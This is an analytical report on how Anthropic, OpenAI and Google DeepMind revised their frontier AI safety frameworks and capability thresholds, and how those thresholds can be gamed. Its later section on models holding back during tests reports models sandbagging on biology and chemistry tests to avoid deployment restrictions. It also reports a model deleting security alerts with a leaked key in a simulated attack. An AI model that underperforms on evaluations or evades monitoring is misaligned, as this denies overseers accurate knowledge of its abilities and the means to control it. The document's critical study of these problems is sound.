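AI self-improvement leaves the least room for a late response. OpenAI's framework treats High in this category as the time to make progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require. A model can reach Critical by speeding up research so that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, perhaps only four weeks. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to secure its research environment well enough to restart one large run. If a generation took four weeks, OpenAI would have produced the next one before it finished the same work for the current one.

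## How often thresholds were revised

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the framework's highest cyber threshold. By then Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. Frequent revision may mean that a company learns quickly, or that it weakens its commitments when they become inconvenient. Telling which requires looking at what changed, when, and who benefited.

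### Fifteen versions in three years

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. Three of these 15 versions were first editions, and the other 12 were revisions.

The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost 13 months. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and the next four versions followed at intervals of 27 to 43 days. The last of these, version 3.4 from 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The next change may come in a separate document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on how fast AI research should go.

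OpenAI revised its first framework after 16 months and announced a rewrite of the second after another 16. According to Axios, it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework for regulators and left the Preparedness Framework in force, so the 2026 document is not a revision. Google DeepMind has revised its framework most regularly, with a new version roughly every seven to nine months, according to the dates on its *Frontier Safety* page.

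The table lists all 12 revisions. Anthropic's reasons come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's come from the announcement it published with its new text. For Google DeepMind, the table draws on AGORA, on a post by Google DeepMind (2025), and on the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Date and version | What changed | Stated reason or purpose | Class |
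|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Added AI research; reduced autonomous replication to a checkpoint; removed two kinds of attack from the ASL-2 security standard; replaced fixed tests with a written case | Fixed methods go out of date; replication at the level first described did not call for ASL-3 | Added, dropped, weaker response, procedure |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind 2.0 | Added deceptive alignment | To cover deceptive models as well as misuse | Added |
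| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Added help for state weapons programmes; split AI research into two levels; withdrew a promise to define tests one level ahead | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Added or split, procedure |
| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | Gave AI self-improvement its own category; dropped persuasion; made Critical cyber easier to reach; gave more weight to misalignment in internal use; added a clause about rivals | Sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance | Split, dropped, moved down, stronger and weaker response, procedure |
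| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | The threat models do not warrant that protection | Weaker response |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added manipulation; sharpened definitions; described risk assessment in more detail | To identify the threats that need the strictest governance | Added, clearer wording, procedure |
| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; kept only the higher AI research level; dropped nuclear and radiological weapons; added sabotage; introduced new reports | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself | Weaker response, moved up, dropped, added, procedure |
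| 2 April 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the use of staff feedback | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Clearer wording, procedure |
| 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added earlier warning levels; raised security against misuse | To act on significant risks before they become critical | Added, stronger response, procedure |
| 29 April 2026, Anthropic 3.2 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power over outside reviews | None listed | Procedure |
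| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons; refined the rules for reports on individual models | To track the threat model better | Moved up, procedure |
| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Added a condition to the AI research threshold; changed who reads unredacted reports | A steady pace of progress should not count as runaway improvement | Moved up, procedure |

### Which changes were most common

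At least ten of the 12 revisions changed procedure. Among the changes to thresholds and responses, additions and splits were the most common, appearing in seven revisions. Four revisions moved a threshold, four weakened a response, and three dropped or demoted a capability. Only two strengthened a response, and two clarified the wording without clearly moving the threshold.

Until February 2026, most of Anthropic's revisions added something to its list, but none of the four since then has. Anthropic moved a threshold three times in 2026, and each time the new text was harder for a model to meet. If a company were equally likely to discover that a threshold was too low or too high, all three moves would be upward one time in eight. That is suggestive, but three cases can't prove much. OpenAI's one clear move, on Critical cyber capabilities, made the threshold easier to meet.

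The revisions were also concentrated on certain thresholds, and five of Anthropic's eight involved AI research. No changelog entry after version 3.0 mentions the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic already has a full set of safeguards. The thresholds it rewrote were for AI research and novel weapons, where its own recommendations call for a level of security against powerful states that it has not achieved. The wording has been most stable where Anthropic could meet the requirements, though this may be because people read a definition more closely when a model approaches it.

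Readers can easily miss whether a revision made a threshold easier or harder to reach. The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) focused on the removal of manipulation, and that of *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) focused on the clause about rivals. Both choices were fair, but the same revision also made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach, which was the change that mattered when Astra arrived.

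Changes to procedure can also be significant. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It called the old approach needlessly complex and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it activated ASL-3. Under the old promise, it would have needed to have tests for ASL-4 ready by then.

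Other procedural changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also lets the company show the unredacted text to fewer employees. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read it, and now the minimum is 200 employees. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth as reasons for this change. Limiting access is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a bad argument.

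### The security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote that lists which attackers ASL-3 security doesn't have to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Perrigo (2025) described the launch as the first real test of the company's policy.

The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger lay in large numbers of outside users. It added that these users were more likely to get an unfiltered model through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the filters on nearly any request, than through a theft. The other threshold then tied to ASL-3 security covered AI research, where the company was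 mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

The argument about biology has a gap because a single thief could post the weights online, and a company can patch a jailbreak but can't recall a published copy. The number of employees who could steal a model matters less than what one of them would do with it. An employee skilled enough to steal the weights might be more likely to sell them to a government than to give them away, but Anthropic didn't argue this.

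Anthropic also didn't disclose whether it could have met the old standard in time, so it is unclear whether the amendment only clarified a definition or allowed Opus 4 to launch on schedule. Either way, the amendment was narrow, because it left the capability thresholds and the filters against misuse unchanged.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed that sentence and divided the policy into what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

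In the row on automated research, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding jailbreaks. It recommends to the industry that a developer at this level make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which means protecting the model's weights from most state attackers. A company could do all the work in Anthropic's plan without achieving the result in its recommendation.

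Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

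In February 2026 Anthropic set a Roadmap goal that, by 1 January 2027, it would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters as effectively as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that targets work when they are ambitious and achievable. But Anthropic chose a target it was moderately confident of hitting, and missing it would not have delayed a model.

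Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first and then changed their minds. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise to pause, and fall behind when it had to honour it
- keep the promise but use an escape clause, which would reward arguments that each new model added little risk
- drop the promise and explain why

They preferred the last of these. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain level. Neither would burden Anthropic much or give a rival an advantage, so the need for collective action doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

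Part of Karnofsky's defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But Williams and Freund found that the 2023 text allowed for this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader warning was added in the second version. Somebody who decided to work for Anthropic in 2023 because of the policy had good reason to think the promise was firmer than Karnofsky's account suggests.

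This is the critics' main complaint. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures are good evidence that the change reduced trust in Anthropic, but they don't show that a pause by one company would have made anyone safer, which Anthropic disputes.

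That month, Anthropic's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He also argued for slowing down and listed steps that Anthropic had taken unilaterally, such as giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. So Anthropic still makes some promises without waiting for its rivals, but it gave up those that could have made it lose its position.

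### The threshold for novel weapons

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Until then, a model met the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help moderately resourced teams that had expert support to develop and use them. To meet it now, the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise that a well-resourced team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that there might be hundreds of these specialists, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the weapon's effects should be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

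Anthropic used the word "revises" for the change in its changelog. Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the new text a clarification of what it had always meant, according to the excerpt in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It added that its earlier arguments for why models fell short would still hold. Those arguments would hold, but only because any model that can't meet an easier standard can't meet a harder one either.

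The new standard looks harder to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, objected that it now counts only help that makes up for a shortage of top experts, as if that shortage were the only obstacle. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reached the same conclusion and questioned Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations after changing the threshold. Opus 4.8 had outperformed the more capable Mythos Preview on two of the relevant tests.

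Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, came out no more than 17 days after the new wording took effect. Anthropic judged that it fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is very close to the old definition, so Anthropic would have found it hard to argue under the April text that the model fell short.

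The new definition's one real advantage is that it suggests an experiment. Anthropic gave six teams 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. If the model can stand in for specialist knowledge, the generalists' teams should do about as well as the specialists' teams. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

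Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion. If all six had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five, so the result is no evidence that the generalists were better. But the threshold requires only that they be as good as the other teams. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest sign that the model might have crossed the threshold, and weighed it against the model's poor performance at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors.

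The rewording did less harm than it might have. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas, so it released the public version, Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biological research. Such filters are much of what its own plan requires once a model crosses the threshold. The main thing missing was security. Anthropic admitted that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the filters, for example by stealing the weights. For a model above the threshold, it recommends security roughly at RAND's Level 4. By finding that Mythos 5 was just below the threshold, Anthropic avoided reporting that its model had crossed it without the security Anthropic recommends to everyone else.

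### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 clause lets the company relax its requirements, with public notice, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar exception in October 2024, which let it lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that in that case it would also press the US government to act.

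Version 3.0 reversed the direction. Under the older clauses, a company starts from strict requirements and may loosen them when a rival is careless. Anthropic now starts from its own more modest plan and tightens it in certain circumstances:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
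- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

One careless company near the frontier is enough to keep the second commitment from applying. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors at the same level, and each has an 80 percent chance of being able to make the argument. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four can make it is only 41 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each of them. In a close race with one careless competitor, OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's would probably lead to similar conduct. Both companies could go ahead with weaker protections than they think the world needs.

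OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they would have to justify. OpenAI would have to depart from its own rules in public, and only after a rival's release, which anyone can observe. Anthropic's default already allows it to continue, but it must analyse its competitors in a Risk Report if it relies on them as a reason. OpenAI's clause also limits how far standards can fall, because the company must keep its standards above those of the rival it is responding to. Two companies with that clause couldn't lower each other's standards step by step, but the least careful developer would set the floor, and that developer may have no framework.

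Anthropic's commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research. In November 2026 it announced for the first time that it had met that threshold. Zinner reports that it was still "evaluating the implications" at the time.

### Telling learning from retreat

When a company revises a threshold, three questions help to tell whether it has learned something or is backing away. Did it make the change before or after a model came near the threshold? Does it cite new evidence? Does the change save it money or time?

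| Change | Timing | Evidence cited | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | An argument about threat models, with no new data | Lower |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after Anthropic called AI R&D-4 increasingly hard to rule out | Slow governments; the difficulty of stopping state attackers | Much lower at the higher levels, with some new reporting |
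| Novel weapons, May 2026 | At most 17 days before Mythos 5 came out | A better account of the threat, with no new data | Lower, though Anthropic added filters anyway |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Three months before its first High rating in biology, 16 before its Critical warning | None | Lower only if a rival goes first |

The change to the novel weapons threshold looks most like a retreat. It came late, cited no new findings and changed the likely result of the next model's assessment. The security amendment follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI's clause came earlier relative to the Critical level, and the company didn't invoke it for Astra, so there is little besides its text to judge it by.

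Version 3.0 is harder to classify because Anthropic cited evidence, but the evidence was about what the company could realistically do and what governments were willing to do. None of it suggested that the dangers were smaller than Anthropic had thought. The company had learned that it was unlikely to keep its promise. The revision was still a retreat for anyone who had relied on that promise, although admitting the problem was more honest than waiting until the promise was broken.

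These questions can also make an honest company look guilty, because people often notice that a definition is wrong only when a model comes close enough for the wording to matter. Suppose honest corrections come late 60 percent of the time and retreats 90 percent. A late change then raises the odds that a revision is a retreat rather than a correction by only half. It is more informative to ask whether the revision makes things harder for the company, because a company has little reason to fake a revision that does. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, for example, added earlier warning levels and required security against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, so there is no need to ask whether it was a retreat.

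Anthropic's July 2026 change to the AI research threshold is mixed evidence on whether companies revise thresholds to avoid meeting them. The change made the threshold harder to meet when models were already very close to it. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new text took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the harder version, although it could have delayed the finding by waiting for measurements of finished models. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have waited.

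## How thresholds can be gamed

Gaming a threshold means following its text while defeating its purpose. A company that wants to avoid a threshold can test the model half-heartedly or interpret every ambiguous phrase in its own favour. Openly revising the threshold doesn't count as gaming, because readers can compare the old text with the new one. Honest mistakes don't count either, because they aren't made to get a particular result.

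Outsiders can't always tell gaming from an honest mistake. If testers leave out a standard technique, the model gets the same low score whether they forgot it or skipped it on purpose. Companies rarely publish the internal discussions that would show which it was, so most accusations of gaming stay unproven. Outsiders can usually establish only whether a choice favoured the company and whether the company disclosed it.

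### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results, for example, reflect what pupils know as long as nobody has much reason to manipulate them. If a school's funding depends on the results, teachers start drilling pupils on old exam papers, and marks rise faster than the pupils' knowledge of the subject.

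Capability thresholds can give companies a reason to keep scores low. Suppose a company announces that a score of 80 percent on a biology test will trigger expensive safeguards. It would then much prefer a score of 78 percent to one of 82. The company could lower the score by making the model worse at biology, which would serve the threshold's purpose. But it could also give the model fewer attempts or worse tools during the test, which would leave the model as dangerous as before. Publishing the trigger encourages this because everyone in the company then knows which scores would be expensive. Hiding the trigger from the public wouldn't help, since the company runs the tests.

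A company that may want low scores on safety tests usually wants high scores on the benchmarks it advertises. If it elicits much stronger performance from a model for a product launch than for a safety test, outsiders have good reason to ask why.

### Weak elicitation

The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at some attack. Given one attempt, it will probably fail. Given 16, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 81 percent. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model passes a simulated network attack if any of 16 trials succeeds, but a test of attacks on web applications measures how often single attempts work. Each rule suits its purpose, since the first measures the best a model can do and the second measures its reliability. But a company that chose the rule after seeing the results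 could put the same model above or below a threshold.

Very small differences can also matter. OpenAI decided that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High for cyber attacks. On the web application test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, and a slightly different setup could have erased it. OpenAI had other evidence that the newer model was better, including a rise from 53 to 80 percent in the share of network scenarios passed, and nothing suggests that the company manipulated the scores.

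OpenAI expected a model with High cyber capability to pass all three of its cyber tests. If each test independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a capable model, such a model would fail at least one test 27 percent of the time.

No developer is publicly known to have weakened elicitation on purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the closest allegation, which is that OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise to test versions of its models that had extra training for the misuse in question. Extra training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so leaving it out may lower the scores. The post doesn't show that any verdict would have changed.

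### Late and missing reports

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. It is a critical account from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

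A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a report on that model, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. That is an inference, and Google may well have done all the testing it should have. But Google's first answer was weak even if it was accurate, because the framework's test is how much performance has improved, and a longer-reasoning mode can improve performance without a new model.

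OpenAI faced a similar complaint in September. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, sorts risks into numbered tiers. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project accused the company of releasing three models since May, including Astra, without assigning any of them a tier. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

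The omission matters little for cyber attacks and biology. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's document has the same wording as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and the middle biology tier matches High, so readers can work out the tier from the published rating. The loss-of-control tiers have no counterpart in the Framework, so nobody outside the company can tell from its published ratings which of them it gave Astra, even though Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI may be able to defend the omission because the document says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

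### Results just under a line

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a rate of dishonesty.)

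The limit concerns behaviour rather than ability, but the same problem would arise with a capability test. A score of 49 percent doesn't show that xAI cheated, because different kinds of training could produce the same score. The company could have trained its model to lie less until it met the limit, in which case the limit worked, or the training could have taught the model to do well only on this benchmark, in which case xAI met the limit without making the model much more honest.

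No company is publicly known to have shortened a training run to stay under a legal compute threshold, though it would be easy to do. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 17 trillion training tokens. Training it on 16 trillion would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and users would probably notice no difference. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because developers rarely publish their training compute.

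### Shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and published a list of places where it had not met "the full letter" of that policy, including tests finished three days late and missing elicitation techniques. It judged that none of the shortfalls posed more than a minimal risk.

This was noncompliance, but it doesn't look like gaming. Outsiders could not have known from the scores alone that the testers had left out best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, so a company trying to hide a dangerous ability would have had no reason to disclose the omission.

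Anthropic's response to the late tests is more open to criticism. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. Both conclusions may have been right, since rushed tests are often bad. But if a company relaxes each rule it breaks, its compliance record will improve even if its conduct stays the same.

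Anthropic has since given its staff more ways to report suspected violations. A policy it introduced internally in February 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because employees are often the only people who know why a test did not use a technique.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as reaching the High level for cyber attacks. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at the High level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated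 California’s new AI safety law*).

The framework requires the safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, though news coverage described them more generally as required before OpenAI deployed the model. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but its system reviewed the model's activity afterwards and so couldn't stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the framework required more than this monitoring.

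In the same report, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which was only on its research list. Four passages in the April 2025 framework are relevant to this claim.

| Passage | What the framework provides | Which reading it supports |
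|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards for High cyber | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | A model with long-range autonomy as well could get past isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's |
| Entry for long-range autonomy | A possible response is to require a misalignment report if the model is also High in any tracked category | OpenAI's, weakly |
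| Arguments allowed in a misalignment report | A company may argue that the model lacks autonomy | The Midas Project's |

The third passage supports OpenAI's reading only a little, because under the Midas Project's reading it would still serve to extend the requirement from cyber attacks to biology. The fourth suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and made its argument about the lack of autonomy there. On balance, the stricter reading fits the text better.

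But the ambiguity predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already said in 2025 that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, and noted that long-range autonomy might also be necessary. Its author, who calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, had no reason to help the company. Once the dispute began, however, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

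Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that proxy tests and its own experts had found that the model did not. Some results in the system card support this. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at a US government centre saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. A model could work for days and still not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires it to be able to complete a severe attack and deceive people where necessary.

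OpenAI's position is hardest to defend on autonomy, which it conceded it had no robust test for. It treated the lack of evidence there as a reason not to act, yet it rated the model High for cyber attacks without definitive evidence because it could not rule that rating out. If it had used the same cautious default for autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards under either reading.

Whether OpenAI was gaming its framework depends on motives that nobody has documented. It published its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring, which a company trying to hide a breach would not have done. But it announced that interpretation just when the stricter one would have required more of it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify the framework in a later version, but the April 2025 text was still in force when it released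 Astra in September.

### Laws that bind companies to their own promises

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to write a vague safety framework. Before the law took effect, an unclear sentence could at worst embarrass the company. Now anyone who reads the sentence strictly can accuse the company of breaking the law, and the attorney general can ask for an explanation. This gives companies a reason to say what they mean before they release a model.

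The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break and breaches of them are easier to prove. A company that finished testing three days late would break a promise to test every three months, but not a promise to test "regularly." Suppose the state could prove a breach of the first promise 80 percent of the time and of the second 10 percent of the time. At the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the expected fine would be $800,000 for the precise promise, $100,000 for the vague one, and nothing for a company that made no promise. A candid list of shortfalls like Anthropic's could now serve as evidence against the company that published it.

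Late changes weakened the bill in this respect. A California Assembly analysis records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. They also removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models. Only the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these, in confidence. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about internal use, and outsiders could follow it only because OpenAI had published the relevant details in its system card. The fine can hardly deter a company that Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion.

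Companies have responded by separating their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. In May 2026, three months after the Codex dispute, OpenAI published its own document for regulators, which it says is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". There is a reasonable case for two documents, since lawyers would delete ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine. But the split leaves the more demanding promises in the document that SB 53 doesn't enforce.

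Stricter minimum requirements would reduce what companies gain from documents with little substance. In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against the year before, according to Fortune (2026). One expert thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

Older laws may still apply to the voluntary promises. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its heading cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The attorney general wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from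 the practices at issue, which could cost far more than SB 53's fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins on the claim about internal policies, a company will gain less by leaving promises out of its legal document, though it may also make fewer promises.

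### Models that hold back during tests

A model can also game a threshold by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In 2026 Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. Apollo also found that Astra often remarked that it might be in a test. OpenAI reported that in some cases GPT-5.3-Codex reasoned that a poor result would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. A threshold can therefore give a model the same incentive to score low that it gives a company. Apollo found that covert deception by GPT-5.3-Codex was rare overall.

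Even occasional sandbagging makes a verdict of "not reached" less reliable. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4 percent. If a capable model would deliberately fail half the tests it could have passed, the test detects the ability only 45 percent of the time, and the chance after the same low score is about 19 percent. Under the illustrative figures used earlier for cheap safeguards, a company should act once the chance reaches about 5 percent, so it should act on this low score if it expects that much sandbagging, but not if it expects none.

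High scores are more reliable than low ones, since a model can't display an ability it lacks, but it can sometimes cheat. In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex had to complete an attack without triggering too many alerts. It triggered too many, but then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar tricks and failed the scenario.

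## Design principles for thresholds that survive surprise

People who write a threshold can't know which capability will surprise them, but they can decide beforehand what to do if a test result is unclear, an incident fits no listed category, or the definition turns out to be wrong. The record since 2023 suggests six rules for doing this. Medicine and flood protection have older versions of several of these rules, because people in those fields have long had to commit to a plan before knowing what they would find.

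### Make the developer rule the threshold out

Safeguards should apply until the developer has shown that a model is below the threshold, as Anthropic's policy began to require in October 2024. This rule gives a company a reason to improve its tests, because the safeguards stay in place if the tests are too weak to show that the model is below the threshold.

The rule needs a standard of proof, or no model could ever pass. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at some attack in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, a developer needs about 300 independent attempts even if the model fails every one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours. At that rate, 300 attempts would take 8,700 hours, or about 12 days with 30 copies running at once. A company could run that test, but it couldn't run 300 attempts in a wet lab, where each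 one takes a novice eight weeks.

Easy-to-run tests can show that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, but they can't rule the ability out in a model that passes them. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) therefore calls for pairing thresholds with "limit evals", tests so demanding that passing one would be strong evidence of the dangerous ability.

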